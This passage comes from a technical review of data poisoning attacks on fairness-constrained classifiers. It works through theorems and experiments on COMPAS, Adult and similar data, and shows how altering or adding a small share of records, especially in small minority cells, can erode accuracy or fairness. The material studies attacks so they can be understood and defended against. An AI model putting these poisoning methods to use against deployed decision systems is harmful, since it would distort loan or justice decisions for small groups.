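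The lower bounds also apply to nasty noise, because the nasty-noise attacker is stronger, but Konstantinov and Lampert left open whether that attacker can do more damage. The calculation for the bank's cell suggests that the damage stays of the same order, since replacing a share ε of the records moves a cell's measured rate by at most about ε/p, whatever the classifier.

### Unfairness without lost accuracy

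An attack that reduces accuracy may attract attention. In their third and fourth theorems, Konstantinov and Lampert proved that an attacker can sometimes make every learner return a classifier that is as accurate as possible but needlessly unfair, again with probability at least one half. For demographic parity, the excess gap is at least ε/(2P₀), up to its maximum. For equal opportunity, the bound is

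(r/(2p))(1 − p/p₁)

where p₁ is the share of the larger group's positives. With the bank's cell shares of 0.04 and 0.60 and an ε of 1%, the excess gap is at least 11.8 percentage points. The bound falls to zero when the two cells are equally large, but Konstantinov and Lampert believe this is a by-product of their proof.

### Demographic parity and the cancellation of group size

Blum and colleagues asked how much accuracy a fairness-constrained learner must lose if it can treat the groups differently and randomise its decisions. They say Konstantinov and Lampert's result shows a constant loss of accuracy, but the first theorem's lower bound is of order ε. The loss can be constant if a learner must match the measured rates exactly and cannot randomise.

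Under demographic parity, the randomising learner loses only on the order of ε. The proof starts with the best fair classifier for the clean data, which has the same approval rate in both groups. Poison changes the measured rate in a group with share P by at most ε/((1 − ε)P + ε). The learner can undo the change by altering some decisions in that group at random. If the measured rate is too low, for example, it approves some of the people it would have refused. As a share of the whole population, the altered decisions are at most

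P × ε/((1 − ε)P + ε) ≤ ε/(1 − ε)

A smaller group needs a larger correction per member, but it has fewer members, so the factor 1/P cancels. The total correction across the two groups is at most 2ε/(1 − ε). The learner may choose a different classifier that looks more accurate on the poisoned data, but poison can distort that comparison only by order ε.

The cancellation applies to the population's total loss, not the loss within the minority. The values below, which are not in the paper, assume the clean classifier approves 60% of each group. The attacker then adds refused minority borrowers until ε is 1%, and the learner restores the minority's measured rate to 60%.

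| Minority's share of the population | Fall in measured approval rate | Minority members with a changed decision | Changed decisions as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 points | 2.7% | 0.54% |
| 10% | 5.5 points | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| 5% | 10.1 points | 8.1% | 0.40% |
| 2.5% | 17.3 points | 12.1% | 0.30% |

As the minority shrinks from 20% to 2.5% of the population, its members become more than four times as likely to receive a different decision, while the share of the whole population affected falls by almost half. A theorem about overall accuracy can make a constraint look safe even when the attack changes decisions for a large part of a small group.

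### Why equal opportunity costs more

Under equal opportunity, the learner has to match approval rates across groups among people who repaid, but it does not know who will repay when it decides whom to approve. In the four-point population from the previous section, it can raise the minority's measured rate only by approving people who look like defaulters. Blum and colleagues compare this problem to finding a needle in a haystack.

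The learner can give up on accuracy in the minority, which reduces overall accuracy by at most P₀, the minority's share of the population. Or it can lower the majority's true positive rate to match the minority's, which reduces overall accuracy by order ε/p because the majority is large. If at least a fixed fraction of the minority repays, p is of order P₀, and the better option loses at most the smaller of P₀ and a constant times ε/P₀. The first quantity rises with P₀ and the second falls, and they meet when P₀ is of order √ε, so the loss can never be more than order √ε. The matching lower bound uses the four-point population with a minority of that size.

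In a fixed population, by contrast, the loss at first grows in proportion to ε. The next table shows losses in the four-point population for a 10% minority and for the minority size that gives the greatest loss at each amount of poison. Losses are shares of all clean people.

| Poisoned records per clean record | Loss with a 10% minority | Largest loss for any minority size | Minority size that gives it |
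|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.70% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 13% |

Cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces the loss in the fixed population by a factor of ten, as the linear theory predicts. The worst-case loss falls only by a factor of about three, because the minority size that produces the greatest loss also shrinks. An experiment that poisons one data set at several levels should therefore show loss rising linearly at first, which would not contradict the theorem.

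A square-root law can also arise without a fairness constraint. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves a lower bound of order √(dε), where d again measures the flexibility of the classifiers, for attackers who want a wrong answer on one particular case. A square-root law in an experiment would therefore not show that equal opportunity is the cause.

### Opposite labels and equalized odds

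Blum and colleagues proved that under equalized odds the loss can stay large no matter how small ε is. They consider a minority whose share of the population is at most ε, so the attacker can copy every minority record and give the copy the opposite label. The training data then contain as many positives as negatives for each set of features in the minority.

No classifier can distinguish the minority's positives from its negatives in these data, because their features are the same. If it approves a fraction q of the positives, it must also approve a fraction q of the negatives. The minority's measured true positive rate and false positive rate are therefore both q. Equalized odds requires the majority's two rates to equal q as well, even though the majority's data may allow perfect decisions. If half of the majority repays, its error rate is

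½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

for every q. Randomising can change q but not the error rate. The poison consists entirely of contradictory pairs, which would not affect a learner that only counted errors.

The loss depends on the fraction π of the majority that repays. The learner can do no better than approve everyone or refuse everyone, so its error rate is the smaller of π and 1 − π. In the invented bank table, two thirds of majority borrowers repaid, so a bank under this attack would approve everyone and be wrong about one third of them. If 95% repaid, it would be wrong about only 5%.

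This attack works at a tiny ε only if the minority is also tiny. Against a 10% minority, as in the previous section, it needs an ε of 9.1%, and smaller amounts of poison do less damage. Adversarial labelling can supply the copies if the attacker has the minority's files, but adversarial sampling cannot, because the copies need false labels.

Blum and colleagues' results for other criteria help to show that poison in a tiny group can do serious damage to decisions for everyone else only if the criterion links the groups' results. Calibration requires that, in each group separately, 70% of the people given a score of 70% repay, and likewise for other scores. The learner can recalibrate one group without changing the other, and the loss is of order ε. Also requiring each score to be equally common in both groups makes the loss constant again. Predictive parity, which requires approved borrowers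 to repay at the same rate in both groups, also allows a constant loss.

The attacks in these proofs do not depend on the attacker seeing the data. Konstantinov and Lampert's attacker for the first theorem chooses at random between two fixed records, and Blum and colleagues' attacker for equal opportunity adds the same record every time. For equalized odds, drawing minority records at random and reversing their labels would have the same effect as the proof's attack in the large-sample limit. All three attacks fit Huber's model. The worst-case theorems therefore differ from the linear theory because of the choice of population and the amount of poison, not because of the assumption of independent data.

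### The smallest attack that cancels the constraint

Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, asked how many records an attacker must alter to make a fair learner return a classifier the attacker has chosen. The attacker picks the records, as in nasty noise, but can change only their labels and group membership. The learner must satisfy equal opportunity exactly and cannot use group membership to make decisions.

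The chosen classifier has to look fair on the altered data, which gives a lower bound on the share of records the attacker must change:

Δ × p / max(TPR, FNR)

Here p is the share of the smaller group's positives, TPR is the true positive rate over both groups together, and FNR is 1 − TPR. Δ is the larger of the two differences between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate.

In the bank's table, the overall true positive rate is 504 in 640, or 78.75%. The minority's rate is 60%, so Δ is 0.1875 and the bound is 0.1875 × 0.04/0.7875 = 0.95% of the records. The attacker can reach the bound by recording nine or ten minority borrowers who repaid, but whom the classifier refuses, as members of the majority. Both groups then have a measured rate of about 79%, without a change to any repayment label.

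For most target classifiers, Jo and colleagues could only give a range for the minimum. Their upper bound comes from an attack that first flips labels until the target has the lowest measured error, then flips group membership until the target looks fair. If the target is already the unique best classifier without a constraint, the first stage is unnecessary and the lower bound is exact. In that case, the bank returns the classifier it would have trained without the constraint. Overall accuracy does not fall, but minority borrowers who repay still have only a 60% chance of approval. On synthetic data, Jo and colleagues made three fair learners significantly unfair by altering 3.2% of the records, although two of them were designed to withstand corrupted data.

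An attacker who could replace whole records would need to replace only eight, swapping refused minority borrowers who repaid for approved ones until their approval rate reached 80%. An attacker who could only add approved minority borrowers who repaid would need to add 40. In all three cases, the number of records needed is roughly proportional to the size of the cell. If the bank had 20 minority borrowers who repaid instead of 40, with the same approval rate, the attacker could cancel the constraint by changing the recorded group of about five people.

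## Poisoning experiments compared with the predictions

The worst-case theorems use a population chosen to suit the attack. Experiments use real data instead, so they are a better guide to how much harm a given amount of poison would do to an actual classifier. Chang and colleagues published the founding experiment in June 2020, in which an attacker chose the records. Earlier studies of fairness with bad training data had mostly assumed that errors were random.

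### The design of the 2020 experiment

Chang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on COMPAS and Adult. The protected attribute was race in COMPAS and sex in Adult. A "positive" is a defendant who reoffended in COMPAS and a high earner in Adult. They enforced equalized odds with either the training method of Agarwal and colleagues, with a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.01, or the output adjustment of Hardt and colleagues, with no tolerance. They ran each COMPAS experiment 100 times with new random splits of the data, and each Adult experiment 50 times.

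Chang and colleagues also made the data easier, because they thought they would learn little about poisoning from a weak model. On the original COMPAS data, logistic regression is right 66.6% of the time, compared with 53% for always predicting the more common label. They trained a different classifier on all the records and called those with the largest losses hard examples, which made up 40% of COMPAS and 10% of Adult. They kept hard examples out of the clean training data and the test data, and accuracy rose to 94% on both data sets. The attacker got a separate pool containing all the hard examples and some easy ones.

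| Cell | Share of clean training data | Share of attacker's pool |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, larger group, positive | 31.8% | 31.1% |
| COMPAS, larger group, negative | 28.5% | 29.0% |
| COMPAS, smaller group, positive | 7.2% | 23.9% |
| COMPAS, smaller group, negative | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| Adult, men, positive | 16.5% | 23.4% |
| Adult, men, negative | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Adult, women, positive | 2.6% | 4.4% |
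| Adult, women, negative | 32.3% | 27.2% |

The paper calls the smaller COMPAS group Black, but the labels appear to be swapped. The group shares it reports match the counts in the 2017 paper cited earlier only if the smaller group is white.

The filter shrank the smallest COMPAS cell from 16% of the data to 7.2%. The same shares imply that it removed about 72% of that cell. The largest cell is 4.5 times the size of the smallest in the filtered data, compared with about twice in the original data. The experiment therefore gave the smallest cell more leverage than it has in the original data, and gave the attacker several hundred of that cell's misclassified members.

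The attack builds the poison one record at a time. It scores each record in the pool by adding the current model's loss on that record to a multiple of the fairness gap that would result if the attacker used the whole budget for copies of it. It selects the record with the highest score, updates the model slightly and repeats. This generally favours people whom the model misclassifies and whose cell is small enough for copies of their records to distort its error rate.

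Chang and colleagues compared this gap-seeking attack with an older one that uses only the loss, and with a variant that also includes the fairness penalty when updating the model. All three had a sampling version and a labelling version.

### Where the poison went and what it did

On COMPAS, the effective attacks put most of their poison into the smallest cell. On Adult, the attacks mainly chose positives, which make up the two smallest cells. The influence function predicts this ranking, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the gap-seeking rule uses the theory's own formula to choose records. The rule scores each record partly by how far copies of it would shift a measured rate, and that shift contains the factor 1/p, which is largest for the smallest cells.

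The loss-only attack has no such term, yet it also seems to have put most of its COMPAS poison in the smallest cell. A likely reason is that the model had learned to predict "negative" for most of the smaller group, so its loss was high on that group's positives. This would give a small cell leverage even without a fairness constraint. The supply of hard examples does not explain the concentration, since that cell held only about 28% of them.

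The next table gives test accuracy in per cent when there is one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, a ratio of 0.1.

| Data and attack | No constraint | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.01 | Exact fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no attack | 93.7 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| COMPAS, loss-only sampling | 87.6 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| COMPAS, gap-seeking sampling | – | 80.6 | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| COMPAS, loss-only labelling | 84.8 | 76.3 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
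| COMPAS, gap-seeking labelling | – | 77.6 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| Adult, no attack | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 92.7 |
| Adult, loss-only sampling | 94.0 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| Adult, gap-seeking sampling | – | 92.5 | 92.2 | 90.1 |
| Adult, loss-only labelling | 89.3 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 84.6 |
| Adult, gap-seeking labelling | – | 85.5 | 80.9 | 81.1 |

The loss-only rows give the best comparison, because all four models in a row received poison from the same attack. On COMPAS, loss-only sampling lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points without a fairness constraint, 12.5 with a tolerance of 0.1, 15.5 with a tolerance of 0.01 and 16.6 with exact fairness. The attacker had designed this poison for an unconstrained model, yet the constrained models lost more than twice as much accuracy.

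At a ratio of 0.2, the fair COMPAS models were about as accurate as a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction and is right 61% of the time on the filtered data.

Exact fairness does not cause the largest fall in accuracy under every attack, although Chang and colleagues say it does. Under gap-seeking sampling, the exactly fair model lost 15.8 points of accuracy, while the model with a tolerance of 0.01 lost 20.4. The exactly fair model still ended up less accurate because it was less accurate on clean data. The two models came from different fairness methods, so only a comparison between the two tolerances isolates the effect of strictness.

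### Who lost accuracy

The larger group lost more accuracy in the fair COMPAS models, while the smaller group lost more in the unconstrained model. Under sampling, the smaller group's accuracy was almost identical in the unconstrained and exactly fair models. Output adjustment apparently left decisions about the smaller group unchanged and made decisions about the larger group worse, as in the invented bank example.

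A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, supports this account. In the clean data, the unconstrained model has a test gap of 0.21 between the groups. Suppose this is a gap in true positive rates, and output adjustment closes it by classifying more of the larger group's positives as negative. Those positives make up 31.8% of the data, so accuracy should fall by 0.21 × 31.8, or 6.7 points. The measured difference in accuracy between the unconstrained and exactly fair models was 6.3 points.

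Under gap-seeking sampling, Chang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.54 on the poisoned training data for an unconstrained model. Closing this gap in the same way should lower the model's accuracy by 17 points. They do not report the unconstrained model's accuracy on clean test data, but it was probably between 87.6% (its accuracy under the loss-only attack) and 93.7% (its accuracy with no attack). The predicted accuracy of the exactly fair model is therefore 70–77%, and the reported accuracy is 71.6%.

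The training method of Agarwal and colleagues also changed some predictions for the smaller group. With a tolerance of 0.01, the constrained model correctly classified about 20% of the poison at a ratio of 0.1 and almost 40% at 0.2, while the unconstrained model correctly classified almost none. To fit the poison, the constrained model had to predict "positive" for more people who resembled the poisoned examples.

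### The size of the measured gap

The formula for measured rates can also be tested against the gap of 0.54. If all the poison entered the smallest cell, which holds 7.2% of the clean data, then at a ratio of 0.1 it would make up 58% of that cell. Suppose the model finds 95% of the larger group's positives and 74% of the smaller group's, which gives the clean gap of 0.21. If the model got all the poison wrong, the smaller group's measured rate would fall to 31% and the gap would grow to 0.64.

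The reported gap is somewhat smaller, as expected if most but not all of the poison went there. By contrast, the linear approximation predicts that the smaller group's rate falls by 93 points from a starting value of 74, which is impossible. As a second check, random records from the attacker's pool also increase the gap, because most of them are hard examples. On the same assumptions, the exact formula predicts a gap of 0.32, and Chang and colleagues report 0.3.

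These two checks support the arithmetic of contaminated cells. They do not test the 1/p law for small amounts of poison, because at a ratio of 0.1 the poison already exceeds the clean mass in the smallest cell.

### Fairness on test data

The constraint applied to the poisoned training data, and it did not keep the models fair on clean test data. At a ratio of 0.1, the gap-seeking attack raised the test gap of the COMPAS model with a tolerance of 0.01 to 0.37 under sampling and 0.39 under labelling, and that of the exactly fair model to 0.53 and 0.55. With no attack, both models had gaps of 0.06–0.07, some of which was probably due to chance, since the test set contained only about 38 people from the smallest cell.

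Chang and colleagues compare these gaps with a gap of 0.26 for an attacked unconstrained model under sampling, and conclude that poisoning can make a fair model more discriminatory than an unconstrained one. But the 0.26 comes from the loss-only attack. Under that attack, the fair models' gaps were only slightly larger, at 0.30 with a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.27 with exact fairness. In the labelling version, the fair models had smaller gaps (0.19 and 0.25) than the unconstrained model (0.28). The conclusion therefore depends on an attack that targets the fairness gap, and the paper reports no test gap for an unconstrained model under that attack.

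### When the attacker runs out of useful records

Sampling attacks were almost as damaging as labelling attacks on COMPAS but much less damaging on Adult. With a tolerance of 0.01, the best sampling attack on COMPAS lowered accuracy by 20.4 points and the best labelling attack by 22.5. On Adult, they lowered it by 2.1 and 12.9 points.

The theory predicts this difference if the Adult attacker ran short of high-earning women whom the model misclassified (hard examples). Chang and colleagues note that their pool ran out of high-earning women at a ratio of 0.077. The hard examples probably ran out sooner. The cell shares imply that about 610 of the roughly 1,180 high-earning women in the pool were hard examples, enough for a ratio of only 0.04. Adding a woman whom the model already classifies correctly raises the cell's measured rate and undoes some of the attack. Consistent with this, the gap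 on the poisoned Adult data rose quickly up to a ratio of about 0.05 and then fell.

The COMPAS result is less general than it looks, because 80% of the attacker's pool were hard examples that the filter had kept out of the clean data. A real broker or clerk would choose from the same population that the clean data came from, and the clean data would already contain many hard examples.

### Predictions and results

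The predictions come from the formulas for measured rates and the analysis of constrained training. The experimental results come from Chang and colleagues, whose paper does not include the predicted values.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest cell has the most leverage | Most COMPAS poison went into the smallest cell, and most Adult poison into the two smallest | Fits, but the gap-seeking rule favours small cells, and nobody placed equal poison in each cell |
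| Leverage grows as 1/p | No experiment varied cell size alone | Not measured |
| Sampling nearly matches labelling while misclassified members last | Sampling did 91% of the damage of labelling on COMPAS and 16% on Adult | Fits, with an unusually rich pool on COMPAS |
| Raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.1 saves 2.9 points of accuracy on COMPAS and 1.5 on Adult | It saved 3.0–7.5 points on COMPAS and 0–4.6 on Adult | Direction fits, size only roughly |
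| The larger group can bear the loss under equalized odds | It lost more in fair models, and the smaller group lost more without a constraint | Fits, but the theory also allows the smaller group to lose more |
| Damage flattens near a ratio of 0.07 on COMPAS and 0.03 on Adult | On COMPAS, two of the three attacks levelled off after 0.1 and the gap-seeking attack kept gaining. On Adult, the gap fell after 0.05 | Partly fits on COMPAS; misfit on Adult, probably because useful records ran out |

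The tolerance prediction assumes that the whole adjustment is made to the larger group's positives. Raising the tolerance by nine points then saves 9% of that cell, or 0.09 × 31.8 = 2.9 points on COMPAS. Four of the six attacks gave savings between 3.0 and 3.6 points, and the two gap-seeking attacks gave larger savings.

The results on Adult and COMPAS do not clearly show whether cell size affects vulnerability. Adult's smallest cell is about a third the size of COMPAS's, so Adult should be more vulnerable. Under labelling, the model with a tolerance of 0.01 lost 99% of its advantage over a constant classifier on Adult and 69% on COMPAS. Under sampling, however, it lost 16% on Adult and 63% on COMPAS. The data sets also differ in their features, filters and supply of hard examples, any of which could account for these differences.

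### Attacks on models without a fairness constraint

Several other experiments tried to make ordinary models unfair. They show that poisoning can change group error rates without a fairness constraint, but they do not show whether a constraint gives small groups extra leverage.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, which appeared two months before the paper by Chang and colleagues, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) adjusted the features of poisoned records by following the gradient of an unfairness measure. They balanced the two groups in the attacker's objective, so each person in the smaller group counted for more, but the victim's training rule did not weight people by group size.

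On COMPAS, the attack caused more missed positives in the disadvantaged group and more false positives in the advantaged one. A standard attack on accuracy changed fairness much less. Solans and colleagues also generated artificial data sets of 2,000 people and found that the attack worked better when the groups were further apart. Poisoned data made for logistic regression also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

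Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, based an attack on the influence function. They made many copies of a positive example from the advantaged group and a negative one from the disadvantaged group. They then used the inverse Hessian to calculate how changing the copies' features would affect a combination of test error and unfairness. They moved the copies in the most damaging direction, retrained the model and repeated the process.

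On German credit records, COMPAS and a drug-use survey, this attack increased unfairness more than the alternatives, including Solans and colleagues' objective. The influence function therefore helps identify which small changes do harm. But Mehrabi and colleagues retrained after every step, so they did not test whether one linear calculation could predict the total effect. Their rule also divided the poison between the groups in advance, so the results do not show which cell an attacker would prefer. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) also describes gradient-based attacks that can target accuracy and fairness together.

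In November 2025, Chan and Tong tested a method that needs no gradients, again on unconstrained models. They used four types of model and three data sets of the same kinds, with gender as the protected attribute. In their main comparison, they added as many poisoned records as clean ones, for a contamination fraction of 0.5.

For logistic regression, the equalized-odds gap rose by 0.83 on both the German and drug data and by 0.77 on COMPAS. The gap reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve combinations of model and data set. Accuracy fell by 24–28 points for logistic regression and by about 41 for naive Bayes, so an attack with this much poisoned data would be hard to miss. The nearest-neighbour model on COMPAS was much more resistant, and its gap rose by only 0.16.

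Little can be learned about the effect of group size from these results, even though the groups were equally large in the drug data and the smaller group made up only 19% of COMPAS. With half of the data poisoned, every cell is close to saturation, and the gap cannot exceed 1. To test the 1/p law, an experiment would have to use far fewer poisoned records than the smallest cell has clean ones.

### Why some subpopulations are easier to poison

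Studies of subpopulations come closer to testing the effect of group size. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tried to make neural networks fail on one subpopulation without affecting their performance on the rest of the data. They usually added mislabeled examples from that subpopulation, and they set the number of poisoned examples as a multiple of the subpopulation's size.

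With one poisoned record per member, the worst-hit group in the Adult dataset lost 47 percentage points of accuracy, and the five worst-hit groups lost 21 on average. In a separate analysis with two poisoned records per member, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

In a side result, Jagielski and colleagues found that splitting the data into 50, 100, 200 or 400 clusters made little difference to the attack's success. The average cluster is an eighth as large with 400 clusters as with 50, so the attacker did similar damage with roughly an eighth of the poison. The 1/p law predicts this, but these models had no fairness constraint. The result is only suggestive, because they reported the worst-hit clusters and some of the smallest clusters had no test examples.

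Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, against learners that treat each subpopulation separately, an attacker is very likely to succeed with less poison than twice the smallest subpopulation's expected size. Larger networks were easier to attack. With one poisoned record per member, the five worst-hit clusters in a set of small photographs lost 33 points in a small network and 62 in a large one. They suggest that larger models learn boundaries more specific to each subpopulation. This agrees with the earlier logistic regression example, in which a small group had extra leverage only when it had its own parameter.

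Size predicted little in the experiments of Rose and colleagues, possibly because their linear classifiers cannot easily treat a subpopulation separately. They tested 12,317 subpopulations in artificial data and 2,736 in Adult, leaving out those that the clean model already got wrong. In Adult, they compared two similarly sized groups of female clerical workers, both of which the clean model classified perfectly. The attack needed poison equal to 7% of the clean data for women recorded as "not in family" and 2% for those recorded as "unmarried".

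Rose and colleagues attribute such differences to the labels of people whose features are similar to the subpopulation's. If many of these neighbours have the opposite label, an attacker can move the boundary past the subpopulation without increasing the loss much elsewhere. If they have the same label, the boundary has to cross them too, which increases the loss on their clean records. In one artificial data set with well-separated classes, the amount of poison needed ranged from just over 5% of the training data to almost 36%.

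A fairness constraint might reduce this protection, because a constrained model has to respond to a cell's measured error rate even when the neighbours' records outweigh the poison. If this is right, cell size should predict vulnerability better with a constraint than without one. Rose and colleagues did not train fair classifiers, so their data cannot show whether it does.

Being small did not always make a group vulnerable in the larger models of Gupta and colleagues either. Whether a small group has extra leverage in an unconstrained network seems to depend on how separately the network has learned that group, which is hard to know in advance.

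### An experiment that would settle the question

An experimenter could vary cell size on its own by randomly assigning people to two artificial groups instead of using the real ones. The groups would then differ only by chance in features, repayment rates and difficulty. Putting 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of people in the smaller group would change the size of its cells without changing the kind of people in them.

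Adult would be large enough without any filtering. It has about 11,700 high earners, so an artificial group with a tenth of the people would contain about 1,170 of them. Contamination of 0.1% would add about 49 records, or 4% of those 1,170, which is small enough that the linear approximation should still work. Higher contamination levels would show where the damage flattens.

The experimenter should choose the poisoned records in advance and use the same ones in every condition, changing only their group label. That would prevent the attack from favouring small cells and ensure that no cell ran out of hard examples. Each set should go into all four cells in turn, because letting an attacker choose the cell would show only which one that attacker prefers.

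For each data set, the experimenter would train an unconstrained model with shared parameters, another with separate parameters for each group, and models that satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds. The experimenter would train each model on the same data with and without poison, because comparing the two versions would remove most of the chance variation that makes small cells hard to study. Testing both versions on a large clean data set would show how far the poison had moved each group's error rates.

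The movement of each group's decision threshold and the extra errors in each group would be more informative outcomes than the fairness gap on clean data alone. A model that must have equal rates on poisoned data will have a clean gap that matches the shift the poison causes, so a 1/p pattern in that gap is nearly automatic. If the smooth analysis is right, each halving of a small cell should roughly double the movement of the smaller group's threshold and leave the larger group's almost unchanged. Under a 1/√p law, the smaller group's threshold would move only about 1.4 times as far with each halving.

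The results would support the hypothesis if the constrained models followed the 1/p pattern and the unconstrained model with shared parameters did not. If the unconstrained model with separate parameters followed it just as closely, the pattern could occur without a fairness constraint.

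## Where smoothness fails in thresholds, constraints and neural networks

The constrained influence function is reliable only if the trained classifier responds smoothly to changes in the data. Real systems often do not. A loan decision is either yes or no, and a neural network can have many equally good sets of parameters. Some of these departures only change the size of the predicted effect, but others can make a large cell as vulnerable as a small one. (The calculations for the invented bank do not come from published papers.)

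### Decisions that change one person at a time

A small change to an approval threshold has no effect on a measured rate until the threshold reaches a borrower's score. A fairness constraint can respond to poisoning in a similar way. Suppose a bank approves 24 of its 40 minority borrowers who repaid, and wants their measured true positive rate to stay within 2 percentage points of 60%. If an attacker adds one poisoned file to this group and the classifier refuses it, the rate falls to 24 in 41, or 58.5%, which is still within the limit. A second such file lowers the rate to 57.1%, and the bank has to approve one more borrower. A derivative can't describe this response, because the first file changes no decisions and the second changes a whole one.

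In a large population the steps blend into a curve. Its slope at the threshold t is the density f(t), which measures how many of the cell's members have scores close to t. Suppose the majority's rate sets a target F, and the bank meets it by moving only the minority's threshold. That threshold is then a quantile of the scores in the minority's cell, as the median is when F = ½. A small share ε of refused poison lowers it by about

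εF / (p f(t))

With p = 1, F = ½ and normally distributed scores, this gives the median's maximum bias of 1.253ε.

Cell size therefore predicts which measured rate falls more, but not which threshold moves more, because threshold movement also depends on density. When F = 0.8 and ε = 0.1%, the measured rate in a 5% cell with a density of 0.4 falls by 1.6 points and the threshold falls by 0.04. In a 10% cell with a density of 0.1, the rate falls by 0.8 points but the threshold falls by 0.08, because the bank has to lower it further to find enough people to approve.

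Cell size better predicts the share of members who receive a different decision. To keep a rate at F, the bank has to approve F extra genuine members for each refused poisoned record, whatever the cell's size or density. The same number of people is a larger share of a smaller cell, so the share with a changed decision still follows 1/p. The lower threshold also lets in defaulters, and their number depends on how many have scores between the old and new thresholds. The experiment proposed earlier, with randomly assigned groups, would avoid the density problem.

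The bank runs out of genuine members to approve when the ratio of poisoned to clean records passes p(1 − F)/F, which is 1.25% for a 5% cell with F = 0.8. If F is 1, as in the four-point population, the bank has no more genuine members to approve even before any poisoning.

### Corners of a linear programme

A linear programme has a best solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Poison moves the corners gradually, but it can also make a different corner the best, and the solution then jumps to it.

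The invented bank is close to such a jump. If the classifier must satisfy equalized odds and can only predict yes or no, lowering the majority's true positive rate to match the minority's gives 328 errors among the 1,000 borrowers. Approving everyone also satisfies equalized odds and gives 360 errors, one for each defaulter. A broker then adds genuine files of minority borrowers who repaid but whom the classifier refuses.

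| Files added | Errors if the majority's rate matches the minority's | Errors if the bank approves everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 360 |
| 2 | 347 | 360 |
| 3 | 356 | 360 |
| 4 | 365 | 360 |

(Errors include those on the added files.)

With three added files, the bank refuses 281 of the original borrowers who repaid and approves 72 who defaulted. With four, it approves everyone, including all 360 defaulters. Total errors on the original borrowers rise only from 353 to 360, so a bank that monitored overall accuracy might miss the change. The influence function predicts that each file adds about nine refusals of majority borrowers who would have repaid. This is nearly right for the first three files but wrong for the fourth, which eliminates all refusals.

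Smaller cells still have more leverage. The jump takes 4 added records in the cell of 40 minority borrowers who repaid, 10 in the cell of 60 who defaulted (if the classifier approves the added records), and 81 in the cell of 600 majority borrowers who repaid. But these numbers also depend on the initial margin of 32 errors between the two corners. If the corners had been tied, adding one borrower who repaid, from either group, would have been enough. When the corners are close to a tie, cell size no longer predicts which cell lets an attacker cause the jump with the fewest records.

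*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) extends output adjustment to several fairness criteria and to classifiers without access to group membership. Like the method of Agarwal and colleagues, it divides each constraint's Lagrange multiplier by the cell's share. The multipliers alone may not determine the decisions, because when many people have identical scores, approval and refusal can tie, and the solution may require the bank to approve an exact fraction of them. The method breaks such ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. Noise of at most σ in each direction adds no more than σ to the error rate of a yes-or-no classifier.

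They also bounded the damage from mistakes in predicting who belongs to which cell. Let e be the size of the mistake, after dividing by the cell's share, and let δ be the allowed gap between groups. For errors counted as 0 or 1, the added error rate is at most

2e / (δ + e)

When the tolerance δ is zero, this bound does not shrink as e does, so it allows a tiny mistake to cause a large loss. When δ is positive, the bound is about 2e/δ for small mistakes. Xian and Zhao constructed a case that matches this dependence on δ up to a constant factor. Their theorem concerns inaccurate predictions of group membership rather than poisoning, but poisoned records can also mislead the bank about who is in a cell.

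### Slack in the constraint

A tolerance also creates a range in which poison has no effect through the constraint. Let c be the amount by which the majority's clean true positive rate exceeds the minority's. If the bank allows a gap of δ, the slack is κ = δ − c. Refused poison in the minority's cell lowers the measured rate by Fs, where s is the poisoned share of the cell. The constraint begins to matter when Fs = κ. Substituting s = ε/((1 − ε)p + ε) and solving for ε gives the contamination needed to use up the slack:

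ε* = pκ / (F − (1 − p)κ)

When the slack is small, this is about pκ/F, so a cell half the size needs about half the poison. The formula assumes that the poison does not first change the classifier in some other way.

The next table shows how much of the gap the bank has to close when F is 0.8 and the slack is 5 percentage points. The slack runs out at ε = 0.33% for a 5% cell and at 1.96% for a 30% cell.

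| ε | 5% cell | 30% cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 points | 0 |
| 1% | 8.4 points | 0 |
| 2% | 18.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 36.0 points | 6.9 points |

The tolerance preserves the ranking of the two cells and sharpens the contrast between them. Between 0.33% and 1.96%, only the smaller cell gives an attacker any leverage through the constraint. An influence function calculated on the clean data would show no such leverage for either cell, because the constraint is not binding there. A test with very little poison could therefore wrongly suggest that the constraint is harmless.

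Many fair classifiers have no slack. If the unconstrained model's gap exceeds δ, constrained training usually reduces it only to δ, so any poison that widens the measured gap has an immediate effect. The constrained models in Chang and colleagues' COMPAS experiment probably had no slack, because the unconstrained gap exceeded both tolerances.

Chance variation can also use up slack. In a data set of 1,000 records, a 5% cell has 50 members, so a rate of 0.8 has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is more than the slack in the table. Across many samples, the sharp bend at ε* would look like a gradual curve. Xian and Zhao's bound on the loss from limited data contains the factor 1/(δp), so a strict tolerance is hardest to enforce reliably in a small cell.

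### Many poisoned records at once

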